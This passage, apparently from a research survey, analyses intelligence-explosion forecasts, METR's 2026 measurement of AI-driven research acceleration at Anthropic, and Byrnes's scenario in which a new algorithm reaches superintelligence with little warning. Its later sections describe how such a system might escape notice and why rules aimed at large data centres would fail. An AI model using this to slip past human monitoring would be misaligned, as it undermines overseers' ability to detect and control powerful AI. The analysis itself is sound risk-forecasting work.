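The standard growth equation allows for some duplication, but it puts no upper limit on the speed of progress. With Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.3 for $a$, a million times as many researchers would make progress 63 times as fast, and a trillion times as many would make it about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

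Some steps in AI research must also happen in order. Each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous one, so more chips let a company run more experiments at the same time but don't make any single experiment much shorter. The company can't avoid this by trying every possible model at once, because just storing every version of a model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, would take a structure vastly larger than the observable universe.

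The agents must also coordinate by dividing up promising directions and learning from each other's results. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. OpenAI's staff coordinated 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but that work involved no slow experiments, and nobody has reported a similar test with ten million agents doing AI research.

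The outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growing number of researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than AI software improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. In the least explosive case, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is right. He expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people at first, because they start with identical knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately.

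He also lists advantages that don't depend on the number of researchers. AI researchers could develop better research taste, and they presumably won't leave to start a competing company. They could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team, although copies of the same model currently share the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

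### Gains that appear only at large scale

Every estimate of the feedback loop assumes that past software progress came from research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that much of it may have come from other sources. Ho's best guess is that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, though anything from twofold to fiftyfold is possible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times more efficient. But the two models don't look nearly different enough to explain such a gain.

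Part of the explanation may be that some inventions save more computing in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho cites, compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a figure above 20,000. Most of the gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

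The large figure is uncertain because the study used no run above 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated the trend across five further orders of magnitude. If it is roughly right, much of the software progress of recent years came from running a few old inventions on ever larger machines. That would also weaken Davidson's point that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, because the growth of training runs would have produced some of the measured gains.

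With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would largely stop. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets might also overlook the next advance as important as the transformer. James Tillman and Davidson discuss this problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). For instance, teaching models to reason before they answer would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

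In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson says that if software progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, the returns to research, $r$, would also halve, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving the earlier median of 1.2 gives 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. But halving that median would probably count part of the effect twice, because Davidson and Houlden had already cut $r$ from 3 to 1.7 to account for the loss of ever larger machines.

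Ho's own view of software progress also gives some reason to expect an explosion. If software has improved tenfold a year, rather than the threefold used in earlier estimates, research may have been more productive than assumed, and $r$ would be higher. On balance, Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before and gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. That is within Davidson's range, so the two disagree less than their arguments suggest.

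### Gains from better data

Better training data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and suggested testing it by swapping old and new ingredients in controlled training runs. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, later ran such a test, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training method and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At the largest size they tried, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using the newest of both made it only about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

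These models used at most 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han warn that small models benefit unusually from carefully chosen text because they have so little room for anything else. They also think newer methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models can't measure.

Data could be a problem for automated researchers if improving it depends on human experts. Companies have hired former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from, but once AI is better than the experts, it can't improve by copying them. New techniques would also lack human-made training data. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people, and no such material would exist for a method that an AI had just invented.

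Forethought expects both effects to slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration. If every step takes 50 percent longer, steps that would have become shorter and shorter still do. That holds only if the percentage slowdown stays about the same, and the slowdown could grow if good data became harder to make at each level. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, adds that public collections of text improved mainly through better filtering and AI-written text, work that machine-learning researchers do without expertise in any other field. Automated researchers could therefore do it too, although each test of a new filter requires training another model.

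### Erdil's slower forecast

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, bases a slower forecast on doubts of this kind. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Erdil said he differed from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much he believed in an explosion with a fixed pool of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real data. In such an explosion, AI would make about ten years of progress in six months by using the same resources far more efficiently. Erdil considers the evidence too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

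Kokotajlo replied that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. This assumes that the automated researchers can find the necessary improvements using the chips they have, which Erdil doubts.

Erdil's timeline has shortened. An earlier interview with Patel, recorded when Erdil was leaving Epoch AI to start a company, opened with the prediction that human-level AI would take another three decades. His median is now 2040, but he also gives up to a one-in-five chance of an explosion before the end of 2029, so governments can't count on having until 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that either of their probabilities is high enough to need a proper plan.

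### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

Whitfill and Wu plan to measure the elasticity with randomised trials, and Epoch AI also suggests studying how software progress changes when researchers run short of computing power. One way would be to give similar teams the same research problem and randomly chosen compute budgets. Cutting a human team's compute to a hundredth creates the same ratio of labour to compute as hiring 100 times as many researchers, so a company could learn something about an automated workforce before it had one.

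The cut in compute would have to be large. The CES formula with equal weights predicts the following output for a team that loses some of its compute.

| Elasticity | Half the compute | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 30% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.67 | 69% | 23% | 3% |

No realistic trial could distinguish these cases by halving compute, but they differ by factors of three when compute is cut to a hundredth of its original level. A trial would also have to last long enough for the teams to change how they work, or it would overstate how essential compute is.

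To measure the limit on parallel work, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed amount of time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether that size increases. Keeping the time fixed would help them separate the effect of crowding from the effect of the problem getting harder.

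Patel and Han would like someone to repeat their data experiment with larger models, which might show whether newer data or newer methods gain more from scale. Such tests quickly get expensive, and only a few companies can afford the training run needed to check whether an invention works at the largest scale. Those companies already hold much of the data that would help. In Forethought's podcast, Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for making that data public.

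## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic let staff from METR, the group that measures how long a coding task AI can handle, examine some of its data. They worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether its AI was speeding up its research. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They published their findings on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

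### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores came from unreleased models, which METR did not request or receive access to. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

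Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to say where a redaction mattered, so the public knows roughly what is missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers have to rely on METR's account of those points.

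METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR added that criticising the redactions might cost it future access. Toner and colleagues had already complained that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and METR's visit was also voluntary.

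### The estimate of 1.9

The public part of the case depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Such an index has to allow for some questions being harder than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula behind a similar index for mathematics:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

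Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a = 1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half of such questions right. Each additional unit of ability raises its score, first to 73 percent, then to 88, 95 and 98 percent. Going from 95 to 98 percent therefore represents the same gain in ability as going from 50 to 73 percent.

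The index is unreliable near the top of the scale, where a few questions can decide how much progress it records. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the models already get most of the questions right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the research abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

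In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks give anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

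The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

METR's overall judgement also takes the redacted evidence into account. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. Still, the result was higher than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

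### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.1 or 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

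The Anthropic staff interviewed had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen what they called "signs of life".

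### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra also works at METR but was not involved in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier growth, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate. Software must then grow three times as fast as before for total growth to double, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If software had supplied two thirds of the earlier growth, it would need to grow only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

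Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Without extra compute, labour would then have to become four to nine times as effective for software to improve two to three times as fast.

That would be enough to start progress at the faster pace. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the speed-up needed today is perhaps ten times.

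| Quantity | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times |
| Software progress | 2 to 3 times |
| Research labour, when the faster pace begins | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour, after several months at that pace | About 10 times |

A tenfold speed-up is worth more than ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

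In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff even four times as fast at everything they do. He said anyone who believed it was should expect advanced AI much sooner.

The second step of Cotra's calculation is the weakest, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute. With an elasticity of two thirds, doubling the pace of software improvement would take about six times as much labour, and tripling it would take about 42 times as much. In that case, either AI is helping far more than anyone reports, or something else explains part of the acceleration.

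In informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold figure, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

### Tadepalli's reply

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that growth in the second kind brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

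Tadepalli borrows an equation from Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

$L$ is research labour, whether human or AI, and $C$ is research compute. If AI makes labour three times as effective and compute stays the same, software progresses $3^{0.55} \approx 1.8$ times as fast. But the company would then have many more ideas than it could test, so an extra chip would be worth more to it. In this equation, the value of one more chip is proportional to $(L/C)^{0.55}$. If chips cost the same as before, the company gains by buying more until compute has also tripled and $L/C$ has returned to its original value.

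Tripling both labour and compute makes software progress exactly three times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 1.8 and compute a factor of 1.6. Dividing the credit on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for factors that multiply, gives labour 55 percent and compute 45 percent. If labour and compute together account for METR's 80 percent, AI's own share falls to 55 percent of that, or 44 percent.

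The same assumption changes Cotra's result. If research compute also tripled relative to its old trend, AI would at first need to make researchers only about three times as effective, instead of nine, to triple the pace of software progress.

Chip prices may not stay constant, though. A company can get more research compute by buying chips in a tight market or by diverting them from customers and training runs, and either way each additional chip costs more than the last. If each doubling of research compute made the next chip 2.5 times as expensive, labour's share of the combined effect would rise from 55 to about 80 percent.

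Tadepalli's argument also requires research compute to have grown faster after October 2025 than before. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes serving customers and training models. Even if research compute had grown fourfold every year, that steady growth would explain steady progress but not an acceleration.

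METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had given it more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips. METR could reasonably credit AI with the combined effect of both, while Tadepalli credits each input with its share. A government deciding what to regulate would need Tadepalli's approach, because it implies that limiting research compute could slow progress even if nobody could limit the use of automated researchers.

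### Measures of individual productivity

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa says others at METR disagree.

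A survey METR (2026) published in May gives lower figures. Respondents estimated that AI tools had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gain in speed is larger than the gain in value because people use AI for extra tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR had some doubts about the size of even these figures.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem by giving everyone the same task. In a pilot, researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each participant eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight.

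| Measure | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's own estimate of their speed | 12 times | Working without the model |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times | 2021 to 2024 |
| Speed of work in METR's survey | 3 times | Working without AI |
| Value of work in METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times | Working without AI |
| Fixed research task with Fable 5 | 1.8 times | The same task with Opus 4.6 |
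| Growth of AECI scores | 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The similarity between the two figures near 1.9 is a coincidence. The pilot compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 on a single task, so its figure excludes whatever benefit Opus 4.6 already provided. But the pilot is direct evidence for one link in the feedback loop, because a newer model helped people do AI research faster than an older one did.

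### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic grades tasks on a scale from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

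According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

Anthropic drew up the task list from about 15,000 pieces of work sampled from its internal records for July. Its own AI, Claude, then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI had led. A small systematic error in the grading could move many tasks across the boundary between AI collaborating and AI leading.

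The 26 percent can't by itself account for a tenfold gain in research labour. Suppose the figure refers to the hours the work used to take, and that this part now takes no human time at all. People still have to do the other 74 percent, so research goes 1.35 times as fast. To reach ten times, AI would also have to make people more than seven times as fast at everything else. (The sum ignores experiments that staff now run because they have become so easy.)

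The growth from under 1 percent to 26 percent in half a year is more striking than the level. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of the year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first ones. That seems doubtful, since companies usually automate the easiest work first.

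### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do, also includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's explanation of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

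Anthropic's statements have moved towards that threshold during the year. In February, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

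By August, Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had less confidence in this assessment than before, because its best tests were saturating. Brinsa explains that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup factor just below two, and that Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

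Anthropic then said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

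The published numbers aren't enough to settle the dispute. The threshold is relative to the fastest sustained rate of past progress, whereas METR used a baseline period that may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was 20 percent faster than that baseline, METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.6, and even before that adjustment its interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. However, the policy also applies if Anthropic expects progress to double, and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

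Tadepalli's argument could matter here too. If faster growth in research compute caused about half of the acceleration, someone at Anthropic could argue that the second condition isn't clearly met. Someone else could answer that AI was the reason for buying the compute. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

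### A jump, a faster pace or a feedback loop

Two years' worth of progress in one year could have happened in several ways. Anthropic might have made one big jump and then gone back to its old pace. It might have permanently doubled its pace. Or its AI might be improving its own successors, so that the pace keeps rising. In the made-up example below, which measures progress in months at the old pace, all three show the same total after exactly one year.

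| Months since October 2025 | One jump, in month 5 | Pace doubles and stays there | Pace rises 11% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 18 | 30 | 36 | 53 |
| 24 | 36 | 48 | 108 |

The case for a jump rests on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this may be simply because Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's previous models, in which case progress could slow again as computing power returned to its trend. Mowshowitz accepts that this was a reasonable reading based on public models alone. But later, unreleased models kept to the faster pace. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, whereas a return to the old pace should have lowered it.

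It is much harder to tell a steady faster pace from a feedback loop, because one average rate since October 2025 can't show whether the rate was rising. In the example, the loop produces 8 months of progress in the first half-year and 16 in the second, or 1.4 and 2.6 times the old rate. METR's interval for the entire year is almost as wide as the gap between those two rates, and estimates for each half-year would have wider intervals.

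In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which kind of curve best fits the growth of AI ability. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of ability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Then it repeatedly hid the later data and checked how well each curve predicted them. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described them best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and then rose two to three times as steeply as the line for older models. Several curves that keep bending upwards also did well on individual measures.

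The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained them for. Epoch warns that the other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

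That acceleration seems to date from the release of reasoning models in 2024, long before METR's turning point in October 2025. This is a reason for caution, because a new way of building models can make benchmark scores rise faster for a long time without AI doing any of the research.

The evidence for a loop therefore has to come from its parts. In METR's pilot, the newer model sped up research more than the older one did, and faster research should lead to better models. But a loop need not accelerate. By Cotra's reasoning, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain a steady doubled pace. Whether it is growing faster than that depends on the returns to research, which nobody has measured for a partly automated company.

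Cotra thinks compounding is a reasonable default, and that naively extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. In the made-up example, the two curves are clearly separate by month 18 (April 2027), when the company with the feedback loop would be progressing at more than six times its old pace.

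## Whether a new kind of AI could appear with little warning

METR, Epoch AI and Anthropic measure the progress of language models. If superintelligence came from a different kind of AI, their measurements might show nothing unusual until somebody had nearly finished building it.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes roughly what he expects: a small group discovers a much better learning algorithm and gets from there to superintelligence within two years, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. ("Foom" is old slang for a sudden takeoff.) AI doesn't have to improve itself in this scenario, so the evidence about returns to research and experiment compute has little bearing on it.

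Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

### One design that can learn anything

Byrnes believes language models will never become superintelligent, whatever their developers add to them, though he doesn't argue for this in the post. He offers the human brain as evidence that something better exists.

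The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes believes the cortex starts out more or less random and learns by one general method. Nobody knows the method. Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories, and simulations based on them do nothing useful.

Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm can do what human brains do, and that AI researchers haven't found it yet. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information for the entire body, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with essentially one brain design invented farming, computers and space rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah.

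Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. To prepare a language model for the job, developers might collect emails and files from successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for practice. A person can open a restaurant and learn on the job without any of this. Reed made a similar complaint about today's models and concluded that superintelligence can't arrive until AI has practised across the economy. But Byrnes expects a design that can learn a new field by itself, as people do.

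### Why the warning would be short

Language models became useful early because they imitate people. They learn to produce the next word a person would have written, and so absorb a lot of knowledge without having to work it out. Byrnes argues that this helps them improve quickly at first but then keeps them from going far beyond what humans already know.

The system Byrnes has in mind would have to learn much more on its own. He compares it to AlphaZero, which started from random play. Most of the work went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and a little more took it well past every human player. Byrnes also mentions deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language around them and created a new sign language with its own grammar. He doesn't think a language model would do that if its training data contained no grammatical language.

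Anything that kept such a system from superintelligence would therefore probably also keep it from doing anything impressive. Investors and customers have little reason to care about a new design until it does something a chatbot can't. If Byrnes is right, each improvement in language models shortens the warning, because a rival design has to be more capable before many people notice it.

Once a system reached human level, its developers could enlarge it, speed it up, copy it and let the copies share what they learned. Bostrom's formula for the speed of progress divides the effort applied to a problem by the problem's difficulty. In forecasts like AI 2027, progress is fast because enormous effort goes into a hard problem, whereas Byrnes expects the problem to become easy enough that ordinary effort would produce fast progress.

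| | Byrnes's guess | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Research between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years in AI 2027, according to Byrnes |
| Time this takes | 0 to 2 years | About 1 year from superhuman coder to superintelligence in AI 2027 |
| Computing for one training run | About 2 × 10²² operations | 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 |

The zeros in the table mean that one training run might produce the first impressive results and superintelligence in the same week. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new design itself would arrive in 5 to 25 years, adding "who knows".

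### Superintelligence on ten chips

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system and run it at human speed. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips and train the system from scratch in a couple of weeks.

These guesses are at least consistent with each other. Byrnes thinks training would take about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, which needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten H100s can in theory perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the run would last

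$$\frac{2\times10^{22}}{2\times10^{16}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 12\ \text{days}$$

Davidson and Houlden assumed that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, 50 times Byrnes's estimate. Ten H100s would take about 19 months to perform that many, but 1,000 would take only six days. One commenter on the post used a lifetime figure of 3 × 10²³ and put the cost of such a run at about $200,000 in 2025, falling to about $30,000 within five years. If an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain existed, a modest company could therefore afford to train it even if Byrnes's estimate is 50 times too low.

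Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to deploy the system before it becomes superintelligent. Training would be so cheap that developers wouldn't need revenue from customers to buy more chips, and engineers' time would be better spent improving the system than turning the current version into a product. Some developers might also delay deployment out of caution. He also doubts that developers would use the system much internally, because it might become superintelligent while they were still testing it.

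Outsiders would then see no product, no revenue and no unusual data centre. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known, so he expects little from rules aimed at large data centres. A group with a big lead could keep the algorithm secret and go slowly, but he thinks this would gain months rather than years.

### Would somebody have found it already?

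Christiano has long argued that people rarely overlook very valuable breakthroughs. Byrnes agrees in general but offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat from 2025. These aren't very convincing, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for such inventions. The history of AI supports him better, because deep learning, the basis of all today's language models, was still a minor research area as recently as 2012.

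His main answer is that the cortex exists, so researchers must have missed something. That follows only if the cortex works differently from present AI, which several commenters doubt. One cites Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The commenter also points out that several newer kinds of neural network match the transformer but don't clearly beat it, which suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale.

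Another commenter, who has modelled the basal ganglia (a group of structures deeper in the brain), thinks the cortex does much the same thing as a transformer. On this view, language models lack an equivalent of the deeper structures, but developers could add one to existing models, and progress might then continue much as it has. Byrnes told someone with a similar idea that AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful components and use them where they help.

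The algorithm could also be more complicated than he thinks. One commenter observes that the genome has room for 20 separate inventions. Because evolution proceeds in small steps, each invention was probably useful on its own. An AI with only a few of them might already be valuable, or it might work but be extremely expensive. Finding the rest could take years.

Another commenter responds by comparing the problem to building a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position. Which comparison is better depends on whether researchers would copy a finished design or invent their own, and nobody knows which they would do.

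### What could slow it down

Christiano also objects that if extra chips, higher speed and many copies are such great advantages, developers will use them early to compensate for a weak algorithm. Those advantages would then already be in use when the system reached human level, so they couldn't produce a sudden jump afterwards.

Byrnes replies that takeoff would be gradual only if something slowed progress, letting the new design do impressive things but keeping it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of anything that would do this.

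Greenblatt suggests in a comment that an early version of a new kind of AI might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain to match top experts. Somebody would still run it in data centres built for language models, perhaps combined with a language model. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That would make the early stages much easier for a government to notice.

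In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that efficiency gains are slow in language models because these models rely on data and computing power. Ho's analysis of software progress fits this account, since many past gains seem to have appeared only at large scale. Byrnes doesn't expect gains to be as slow in a brain-like system, but this is a prediction about an algorithm that nobody has seen.

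Greenblatt also examined a training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40, it went from about the level of the 1,000th best human Go player to better than the best, while its total computing less than tripled. This seems to support Byrnes, but Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. Go and chess programs as a whole also took many years to pass through the human range.

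How much delay this implies depends on how many chips the first skilled version needs. If it needs ten H100s, 300 times as many is 3,000, or about 0.2 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If it needs 100,000, 300 times as many is 30 million, nearly 18 times what OpenAI had. Byrnes's argument therefore depends more on his guess about how much computing power the system would need than on the comparison with AlphaZero.

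Greenblatt gives about a 3 percent chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes describes a much broader scenario, which could take up to two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10 percent chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

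Byrnes's case is hard to check, partly because he avoids describing the algorithm in detail for fear of helping someone build it. One commenter complained that Byrnes gives some justification for the uncontroversial claims in his post but only intuition for the controversial ones. That criticism seems fair for the computing estimate and the figure of 30 person-years, on which most of his conclusion depends.

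### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

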